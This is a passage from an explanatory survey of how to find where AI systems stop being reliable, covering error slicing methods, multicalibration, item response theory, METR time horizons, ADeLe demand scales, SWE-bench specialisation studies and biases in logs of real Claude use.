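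Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff prompts a language model to describe how some questions the system got right differ from some it got wrong. QualEval uses a language model to draw up a single list of, say, 20 capabilities and assign each question to some of them. On held-out questions from a mathematics benchmark and a set of real conversations, performance was lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree identified. In another test, the researchers invented results for an imaginary system with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree usually identified those weaknesses more accurately than the other methods. For a list of 20 weaknesses in mathematics, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree in language model use, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

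Training on newly generated questions aimed at the weaknesses also improved a small Llama model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics questions. That would be unlikely if most of the weaknesses were noise. Some may still be false alarms, because EvalTree tests many nodes without correcting for their number. Zeng and colleagues leave any adjustment to the user's choice of τ.

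A weak node can also point to a problem with the grading. On data from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, EvalTree found a node about sensitive communication where two small open models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of its prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Skills from worked solutions and internal concepts

The skills a question requires may not be obvious until someone solves it. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) therefore asked GPT-4o to write out a solution to each question and name the skill used in each step, at several levels of detail, from "perception" down to "treble clef recognition". The researchers did this for about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and put questions that shared a skill into the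 same slice, whichever benchmark they came from.

The solutions contained 128,000 differently worded skills, but only 278 of them applied to at least 100 questions. Those 278 were enough to show large differences between models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4 points of each other overall, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

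Other models judged 94% of the labels relevant, and people checking a smaller sample agreed with those judgements 93% of the time. The labels were about as relevant on questions that GPT-4o got wrong. This check measures whether the listed skills are relevant, but not how many skills GPT-4o left out.

Low accuracy on a slice doesn't prove that the system lacks the skill, because most questions need several skills. If questions about unit conversion usually include a chart, a system that can't read charts will seem bad at unit conversion. Moayeri and colleagues checked for this by turning individual solution steps into separate questions and asking each one five times, since conflicting answers can't all be right. Models gave conflicting answers more often on skills where their slice accuracy was low (the correlation was −0.675), so the slices reflected the named skill to a fair extent.

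Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take their slices from inside a language model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts, most of them inactive at any moment. Another model gives each concept a name, such as "cooking time durations in recipe instructions". A question can belong to a concept to a greater or lesser degree, so the score for a concept is a weighted average:

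score = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here m is the model's mark on a question, from 0 to 1, and s is how strongly the question activates the concept. If three questions have activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gets only the first one right, the score is 60%. The method then averages the scores from different benchmarks with equal weight.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ten benchmarks. The model scored highest on concepts related to programming and eagerness to help, and lowest on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, dates and durations, and palindromes. The method can reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to list, and shows which concepts a benchmark barely covers.

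The scores need to be treated with caution as evidence of weakness, though. The dictionary for this model has more than 45,000 concepts, and a language model judged at most 35% of them relevant to any one benchmark. A concept counts as a gap when its score is almost zero, which is most likely to happen by chance when few questions activate it. Concepts about professional boundaries were among both the lowest-scoring and the least covered. Bohacek and colleagues also point out that a concept may score badly only because it appears in the hardest questions. Rating difficulty separately could help detect this. The method also can't find a weakness in anything the model has no concept of.

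### One task, several success rates

Even well-chosen slices can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same task. Suppose a law firm is deciding whether to trust its AI system with a lease written in German. The system has succeeded on 120 of 200 German documents (60%) and 360 of 400 leases (90%), and the firm requires 80%. The task is outside the system's competence boundary if the firm counts it as a German document, but inside if the firm counts it as a lease.

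Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapt their definition from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The problem arises when a case belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group contains the other. They describe a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian, so the chance that he paid could be 1%, 90% or 67%.

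The traditional advice is to use the most specific group with reliable data. For the firm, that would be German leases. But if the log contains only two, and the system succeeded on one, the Wilson interval runs from 9% to 91%. Adding details, such as whether the lease is a scan or who the landlord is, soon leaves a group with no past cases.

The firm could instead use a predictor, a formula that gives every task its own probability of success. A predictor is calibrated if about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance succeed, and likewise for every other value. Calibration over the whole log isn't enough. A predictor that gave every invoice in the first section's example a 94% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but that figure would be far too high for the handwritten ones.

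Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every slice on a chosen list, even if the slices overlap. An algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a slice, or a set of tasks within a slice that all received the same prediction, where the average prediction differs from the success rate. It shifts those predictions by the difference and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by wg², where w is the share of all tasks whose predictions shifted and g is the size of the shift. The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops.

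A multicalibrated predictor therefore won't overestimate success on average for German documents, leases or any other listed slice that has enough cases. But several predictors can pass the same test. One might give every German document 60% and every non-German lease 90.2%, while another might give every lease 90% and every German document that isn't a lease 59.7%. Both match the firm's success rates for German documents and for leases. They differ by 30 points on German leases, and the log has only two of them, too few to show which predictor is right.

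Roth and Tolbert argue that this matters less when there are many predictions to make. The tasks on which two predictors disagree form a slice of their own. If the firm then handles 200 German leases and the system succeeds on 130 of them, or 65%, the prediction of 90% is clearly wrong and the firm can correct it. After repeated corrections of this kind, two well-tested predictors can't differ greatly on a large share of the firm's tasks.

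Multicalibration doesn't answer the question for the single lease on the lawyer's desk today. It also provides no guarantee for slices missing from the list. If the system fails on leases with handwritten amendments and no label records those amendments, a predictor can be right about leases on average but wrong about every lease of that kind.

### When a slice is good enough to use

A slice can help decide who should do a task only if we can tell whether the task belongs to it before anyone attempts the task. Some slices on ZenoHub don't meet this requirement because they depend on the system's output or on how many steps an agent took. EvalTree can place a new question by labelling it and following the closest match at each branch, provided that the labelling model needs only the question. Moayeri and colleagues used their skill labels to send each question to whichever of three models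 had the best record on the skills that question required, which raised accuracy by about 3% compared with using a single model. But GPT-4o had to write out a solution to each question before labelling it, which makes the labels awkward to use for deciding who should solve the question.

The slice should also be stable, so that a task gets the same label each time. Labelling errors distort rare slices most. In the invoice log, suppose a labelling model finds all 500 handwritten invoices but also wrongly labels 5% of the 9,500 typed ones as handwritten. The slice now has 975 invoices, and its measured success rate is 75% instead of 56%. A simple check is to label a sample twice, with different models or different wording, and compare the results.

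Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of concept scores 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the questions each time. The scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, but this understates their uncertainty because any two runs share most of their questions. The error from sampling the questions would be roughly twice as large. When they used a different model's concept dictionary, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts, so a broad theme such as dates and times is safer to act on than one concept within it.

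Finally, a slice's weakness has to appear again in new cases. Zeng and colleagues found weak slices on one mathematics benchmark, then placed questions from a second, college-level one on the same tree. Accuracy on the new questions that fell in weak slices was also generally below the chosen level. For each of three models, Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy by skill on a text-only benchmark with accuracy by skill on benchmarks that mostly include images, and found correlations of at least 0.79. Both results suggest that skill labels capture something that carries over to new questions.

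An error cluster needs a stricter check, because the algorithm chose its members for being errors. Someone who hasn't seen the outcomes should apply the cluster's description to new tasks, and the analyst should grade all the tasks that fit, or a random sample of them.

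## Does difficulty mark the limit better than subject matter does?

Most of the slices so far have sorted tasks by subject, type or skill. But a subject like contract law includes both trivial and very hard questions, so its success rate is also an average and can hide the point within the subject where the system starts to fail. Slicing by difficulty might locate that point better. For that to work, difficulty would have to mean much the same thing across subjects, and someone would have to be able to judge it before the system attempts the task.

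### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Examiners have long had to compare pupils who answered different questions. Item response theory does this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is ability and β is difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

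The formula fits the office's log of easy and hard tasks, used earlier to illustrate Simpson's reversal. If system A has an ability of 0.43 and system B an ability of 0, and hard tasks have a difficulty of 0 and easy ones −1.76, the formula gives A success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 61% on hard ones, and B rates of 85% and 50%. All four are within about a point of the real rates. One gap in ability and one gap in difficulty therefore explain all four rates, whatever mix of tasks each system received.

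If A had been better on easy tasks and B on hard ones, no set of ability and difficulty values would have fitted the results. That pattern would be specialisation, where a system does better or worse on particular tasks than its overall ability and the tasks' difficulty predict.

The two-parameter version of the formula adds a slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

In an exam, each question has its own slope, and a steep slope means the question sharply separates strong candidates from weak ones. An analyst can also fit a curve of this shape to one AI system's success rate on tasks of increasing difficulty. The slope then describes how quickly the system goes from usually succeeding to usually failing. The table shows three systems that all have an ability of 3.

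| Difficulty | Slope 4 | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 27% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 12% | 27% |

Only the steepest curve comes close to having a sharp limit. If a use requires 95% accuracy, that system is competent up to a difficulty of about 2.3, and the other two systems don't reach 95% even on the easiest tasks in the table. Success falls from 95% to 5% over a range of 5.9/a units, which is 1.5 units for the steepest curve and nearly 12 for the gentlest. Within that range, a user who knows a task's difficulty still can't be confident of the result.

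### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The best-known curve of this kind for AI agents comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve reaches 50%, so it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

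In February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR's collection had few tasks that long. When METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks.

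The slope is clearer in an older model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% horizon for it as 25 minutes. Because METR measures time on a logarithmic scale, those two points determine the rest of the curve.

| Chance of success | Human working time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
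| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 5% | 85 hours |

A firm that requires 95% accuracy would put the boundary at about four minutes, 37 times shorter than the headline figure. The rows far from 50% are extrapolations and could be very inaccurate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

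A gentle slope can arise because every two-hour task has about a 50% chance of success, or because the system always succeeds at some two-hour tasks and always fails at others. For GPT-5 it was mostly the second. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on all six attempts, failed about a third on all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

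Something other than human working time separates the tasks GPT-5 can do from those it can't. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their time horizons vary between domains. It expects these horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Human working time is therefore a rough guide within software and probably a poor one for comparing software with a field like negotiation.

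### Eighteen scales instead of one

Length and difficulty aren't quite the same thing either. If a system gets 97% of simple sums right, it will get all ten sums on a worksheet right only 74% of the time, although no single sum is harder. METR tries to avoid tasks that split into independent pieces like this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) goes further and makes length only one of 18 scales. Its method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has five steps.

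1. Write the scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example tasks per level.
2. Rate the tasks. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.
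3. Draw a curve for each scale. For each level, take the system's success rate on questions where no other demand is higher than that level. This stops a hard piece of logic from looking like a gap in chemistry.
4. Find the level at which each curve reaches 50%. That level is the system's ability on the scale, and the 18 abilities make up its profile. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.
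5. Predict single tasks. If a task demands level 4 on a scale where the system's ability is 2, it will probably fail. For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model on each system's past results, using the 18 demand levels and how easy the answer is to guess.

An ability score of 4.3 means a 50% chance of success at level 4.3, so ADeLe's profiles, like time horizons, are less useful to anyone who needs 95% success. Their advantage over success rates is that adding hard questions to a test lowers the success rate but should leave the ability score unchanged.

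Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They measured how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. This is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies. They compared the demand levels with two other predictors, one that used the average embedding of the question's words and a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

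| Questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On questions from entirely new benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.75, while both alternatives dropped much further. The predicted success rates were also close to the real ones, with a typical error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

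Comparing ADeLe's difficulty scales with word embeddings comes close to testing difficulty against subject matter, because the average embedding of a question's words mostly reflects what the question is about. The embeddings did almost as well as the scales on familiar tasks, but the gap was wider on new ones. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because five of the 18 scales are fields of knowledge and ADeLe measures difficulty within subjects as well as across them.

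Zhou and colleagues note that predicting from a model's overall average would give an AUROC of 0.5, since every question gets the same chance of success. These figures don't include a more demanding comparison, which would predict from the model's success rate on each question's own benchmark. Some of the 20 benchmarks are much harder than others, so a predictor can get a good AUROC partly by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones.

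Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This probably refers to GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

A difficulty scale is most useful if there is a level below which the system hardly ever fails. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for one in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024) and didn't find it. The GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models they tested did better on tasks that people considered easy, but still made mistakes on them, so users couldn't safely stop checking at any level of difficulty.

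Those models are now several generations old, and later ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The curve above gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of success on a task that takes a person one minute. Microsoft's summary describes a model that scores above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones. Success rates now fall as tasks get harder, as people expect, and they are much higher on easy tasks than before, but still below 100%. If only one error in a thousand is acceptable, a task being easy is still not enough reason to skip the check.

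### What other models' failures reveal

Difficulty can be measured without people, by how many other AI systems fail a task. A task that most of them fail is hard in the sense that matters to someone choosing an AI system. Shi and Assunção's *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (November 2026) is the most direct test of how much this measure explains. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which an agent has to edit a project's code until the tests pass.

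The main data were 3,492 runs by seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model tried each issue once, and 994 runs failed. Shi and Assunção scored each issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that had failed it. Among the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps, this score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, although it contains no information about the run or which of the seven models produced it.

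They compared it with predictors that read the agent's reasoning, commands and results so far, as most warning systems for agents do. Those predictors scored only 0.62 to 0.63. Adding one to issue difficulty and the model's identity produced a change in AUROC statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions they tried.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps interpret a figure like 0.92. An agent attempted two issues ten times each, and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could give every run of the first issue a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, it would rank 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and 18 would be ties. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.90,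 but it couldn't identify which run of the first issue would fail.

That would be a serious fault in an alarm meant to stop a run partway through, but it matters much less for finding a competence boundary, which helps people decide which tasks to hand over before a run starts.

### Is another model better at this particular issue?

A firm can learn a lot from other systems' records if systems mostly find the same tasks hard, but each system needs its own detailed record if they specialise. People often argue for specialisation by citing how many more tasks a group of models can solve than the best one alone. In Shi and Assunção's data, the best of seven models solved 76.8% of issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one model. When only one of two models solved an issue, it was the generally weaker one 24.6% of the time.

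Neither figure proves much. Suppose model A solves every issue with a probability of 0.7 and model B with a probability of 0.6. Together they would solve 88% of issues, 18 points more than A alone, although A is the better choice for every issue. The extra successes come from having a second try, and running A twice would solve even more, 91%.

To see how much of the real gap chance could explain, Shi and Assunção built what they call a no-specialisation reference.

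1. Estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each issue from the real results, using the Rasch formula. Repeat this with the two-parameter formula, which also gives each issue a slope.
2. Use those estimates to calculate every model's chance on every issue. Under either formula, all issues rank the models in the same order.
3. Simulate a result for each attempt from these chances, and repeat the whole simulation 500 times.
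4. Compare the real gap, and the real share of wins by weaker models, with the range in the simulations.

The eight comparisons covered the seven models and a larger set of 23. None showed significantly more specialisation than chance would produce.

A single attempt per issue can't separate a bad run from a real weakness, so the study also included a pilot on older data, in which two Llama models had each attempted 522 issues at least four times. The pilot estimated how much of the variation in outcomes came from each source.

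| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue | 53% |
| Chance differences between runs | 42% |
| Specialisation | 4.6% |

This leaves almost nothing for the overall difference in ability between the two models to explain. The models did specialise. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on an issue in one half of the runs, it won again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with an expected 19%. But these repeated wins occurred on only about 15 issues.

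Choosing a model for each issue therefore gained very little. In the pilot, picking the model that had done better on each issue in earlier runs raised the success rate on new runs by 0.09 percentage points. In the main data, a router that chose among the seven models from the text of a new issue gained 0.41 points over always using the best model. By contrast, passing every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points, although that gain depends on detecting every failure.

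The share of variation in results due to chance matters as much for a track record as the share due to difficulty. No way of dividing up the record can predict differences between runs of the same task by the same model. Newer models show these differences too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-35B, given ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, had both successes and failures on 35% of them.

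### How far to trust these shares

Shi and Assunção acknowledge that they haven't measured how much specialisation the reference could detect, so finding none beyond chance doesn't prove that there is none. The router's result is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +2.9 points, so the true gain could be almost as large as the 3% that Moayeri and colleagues got by choosing models with skill labels.

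The 4.6% comes from two models of the same family, which probably learned from similar data and so are likely to share strengths. Models from different companies might differ more, but the seven recent models came from different companies and showed no clear specialisation either.

Some of the apparent difficulty may come from faulty grading. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. The audit found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Nearly every model fails a task with a faulty test, so the task counts as very difficult and makes difficulty look like a better predictor of failure. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of all failures were on 64 issues that none of the seven models solved, and some of those issues may be impossible rather than hard.

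The most important qualification is that a difficulty score based on other models' failures covers everything that makes a task hard for AI systems, which can include its subject. If every system reads handwriting badly, the measure treats the weakness on handwritten invoices as difficulty rather than specialisation. The small share for specialisation therefore means that different systems are likely to be weak on the same tasks, not that subject matter is irrelevant. A firm can use other systems' records to find those tasks. Similarly, in Kawano and colleagues' experiment on 34 task types, earlier models' results on each question were by far the best predictor of how phi-4 would do.

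### Evidence for several abilities

Other studies find more than one ability, though some support this less strongly than they seem to. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies a version of item response theory in which each model can have several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method had no information about what each benchmark was for, and it repeatedly found two abilities, general reasoning and safety.

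These abilities don't always match the benchmarks' labels. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety, so a low score may mean that a model misread the questions. A single benchmark can also measure several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension couldn't account for results on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, but it didn't establish what the other dimensions were.

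But safety here largely means refusing harmful requests, which depends more on how a model behaves than on how hard a task it can do. The six reasoning benchmarks, which range from science questions to following instructions, all correlated with the single reasoning ability, at between 0.67 and 0.97. That supports a common scale for much intellectual work. However, the correlation for competition mathematics was 0.70, which accounts for only about half of the variation between models, so other factors may matter too.

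BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out results on individual questions, compared with 70% for a method that used each model's overall benchmark score to predict its result on every question. The simpler method ignores differences in question difficulty, so the gain could come mainly from accounting for difficulty rather than from including the second ability. All 100 models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

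Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divide mathematics alone into 35 abilities, such as algebra, geometry and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it needs, and experts checked the labels. The researchers then estimated all 35 abilities for 41 models. Their predictions for new questions had AUCs of roughly 0.8, both on the benchmark used for the estimates and on others, whereas a standard statistical model with a single ability had an AUC of only 0.50.

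That comparison doesn't show that 35 abilities are better than one. A new question has no record of failures, so the researchers gave every new question the same difficulty. The one-ability model therefore predicted the same chance of a correct answer for each, which guarantees an AUC of 0.50 for any one system. The 35-ability model could still use the labels. If all 41 models are bad at calculus, a calculus label indicates difficulty, even if no model has a special weakness there. A fairer comparison would have given the one-ability model an estimate of how hard each topic is.

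Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's estimated abilities agreed across benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions on each of the three benchmarks, 14 had correlations above 0.5 in every comparison. These correlations don't establish that the abilities are separate, because a generally strong model will score high in both algebra and geometry on every benchmark, and that alone could produce them. Establishing a separate geometry ability would require showing that geometry scores on one benchmark predict geometry scores on another better than algebra scores do.

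ADeLe gives better evidence, because it estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while training them to reason step by step improved their logic and mathematics, even in fairly small models. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one can therefore have similar average scores but fail on different tasks. There may still be few distinct abilities, since Zhou and colleagues predicted success about as well with six of their scales as with all of them.

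### Are software issues too uniform?

The issues in SWE-bench Verified are more alike than the tasks at a law firm or hospital. In each one, an agent reads code, edits it and runs tests. The models all used the same software, and a program graded the results. If two models differed mainly in their knowledge of tax law or their ability to read a chart, these issues would hardly reveal it. Shi and Assunção's 4.6% is therefore good evidence about this kind of work but weak evidence about the range of tasks a general assistant receives.

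Comparisons across broader fields do show differences between current models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. If a single ability explained all the scores, Astra should also lead in software, but it scores 164 there against Fable's 167. Astra holds the record in mathematics, at 170. These are small differences between strong models, so a firm might use them to choose a model for programming, but they are little help in finding where either one becomes unreliable.

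A larger difference may lie between work that a program can check and work that takes judgement. METR's November update included some tasks that take judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. All current systems seem to share this weakness, so it wouldn't appear as specialisation in a comparison of models. But a manager who judged difficulty by how long the work takes a person could easily overestimate how well a model would do judgement work.

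Whether difficulty or subject matter marks the limit better seems to depend on how wide a range of work the log covers. Within one fairly uniform kind of work, difficulty probably does much better than finer divisions by subject. Across different kinds of work, a few broad divisions still matter, particularly those between knowledge and reasoning and between checkable work and judgement. It makes sense to start with those and split each by difficulty before trying dozens of narrow subjects. With 10,000 tasks, four broad kinds and five levels of difficulty would leave an average of 500 tasks per group.

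### Judging difficulty before anyone tries the task

Sixteen other models usually won't have attempted the lease on a lawyer's desk, so the firm has to estimate a task's difficulty from the task itself before using it to decide who gets the task. Krsteski and Meyer tested how well this works on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, which included programming, web navigation, mathematics and office work. They used the Rasch formula to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict that difficulty from the task's description.

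Their main clue was uncertainty in a language model's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about a task without carrying it out. Smaller models then read this text and, at each point, assigned probabilities p to the possible next words or parts of words. The entropy at that point is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

which is zero if the next word is certain and high if many words are about equally likely. Krsteski and Meyer combined the average entropy, its changes over the text and the disagreements between models with simpler features, such as the length of the description.

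The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and true difficulty within each benchmark, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything combined | 0.40 | 0.23 |

These correlations are low. In a related test with the same method, the predictions put two tasks in the right order 68% of the time for a familiar benchmark and 60% of the time for an unseen one, where chance would give 50%. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the predictions used about 25 times fewer tokens than ten real attempts per task.

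Earlier work had reported much better results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a predictor that used only information available before the run had an AUROC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified. Krsteski and Meyer explain why such figures can mislead when they pool the results of many agents. Stronger agents succeed more often, so a predictor can rank successes above failures by knowing which agent is stronger. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.72. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.81, although neither method can say which of two tasks in a benchmark is harder. (This doesn't affect Shi and Assunção's 0.92, because their difficulty score ignored which model was running.)

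The time a task takes people helps a little in predicting how difficult it is for AI agents. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.4 and 0.5 on the 1,676 tasks for which human times were available. A firm that already records how long such jobs take its staff can use those times as a rough difficulty scale and check it against its own graded log. The firm has no such log for a new kind of work, and Krsteski and Meyer's predictions were least accurate on unseen benchmarks.

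## What does a log of real use fail to record?

A firm that checks a difficulty scale against its own log assumes the log represents each slice fairly. Logs of real use often don't, because people choose which tasks the system gets, check only some of the results, and may use a grader that judges some subjects more accurately than others. A larger log reduces the chance errors in small slices, but it doesn't reduce these problems.

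### The tasks people choose to delegate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed breakdowns of real use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from Claude's chat product and a million records from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The data come from one week in November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's January 2026 summary. Claude read each conversation and estimated whether the task succeeded, how much schooling someone would need to understand the request, and how long a person would take to do the task alone.

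Claude succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records. In chat, success varied little with complexity, from 70% on requests that needed less than a high-school education to 66% on college-level ones. Success fell faster with task length in the API data, from around 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. METR's 50% time horizon for the same model was about 2 hours.

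One reason for the difference is that METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, whereas Claude's users choose which tasks to bring. Suppose a system could complete 40 of every 100 ten-hour tasks that come up in an office. Staff can often tell which ones it will fail, so they give it 32 of the 40 it can complete and only 18 of the 60 it can't. Its recorded success rate is 32 out of 50, or 64%, instead of 40%. Staff have less reason to be choosy about ten-minute tasks, so the recorded success rate falls less with task length than the true rate does. Appel and colleagues add that a better model might not improve these figures, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks.

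A log can also contain very few cases of a task because people choose not to give it to the AI. Anthropic's June 2026 report combined a survey of about 9,700 Claude users with data on how they used it. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI can't do, which may be why few people try. The log has too few cases to show whether they are right.

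Chat users can also correct Claude. If a system gets half of its tasks right at first, and users notice half of the failures and fix half of those, success rises from 50% to 62.5%. An API record contains a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so it leaves out any later recovery. We can't tell from the data how much of the difference between chat and the API comes from corrections and how much from the choice of tasks. But a firm that wants to automate a kind of work shouldn't rely on a success rate that people achieved by supervising the system.

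Some people are also better at getting good results. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after also controlling for model, country and purpose. The longer-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, but others who found it unhelpful may have left before the data were collected, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

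This matters for slices because different tasks attract different users. In the same data, from February 2026, AI research and revising manuscripts were among the tasks with the longest-standing users, while writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those with the newest. A gap of 3 or 4 points between two such slices could be due entirely to differences between their users.

The difference may be larger for agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. In comparable sessions, users Claude rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate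 or better. However, Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made the user look less expert.

### Results that nobody sees

A log can also lack outcomes for tasks that the system did attempt. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem that arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Their main example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. A court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a detained one would have returned.

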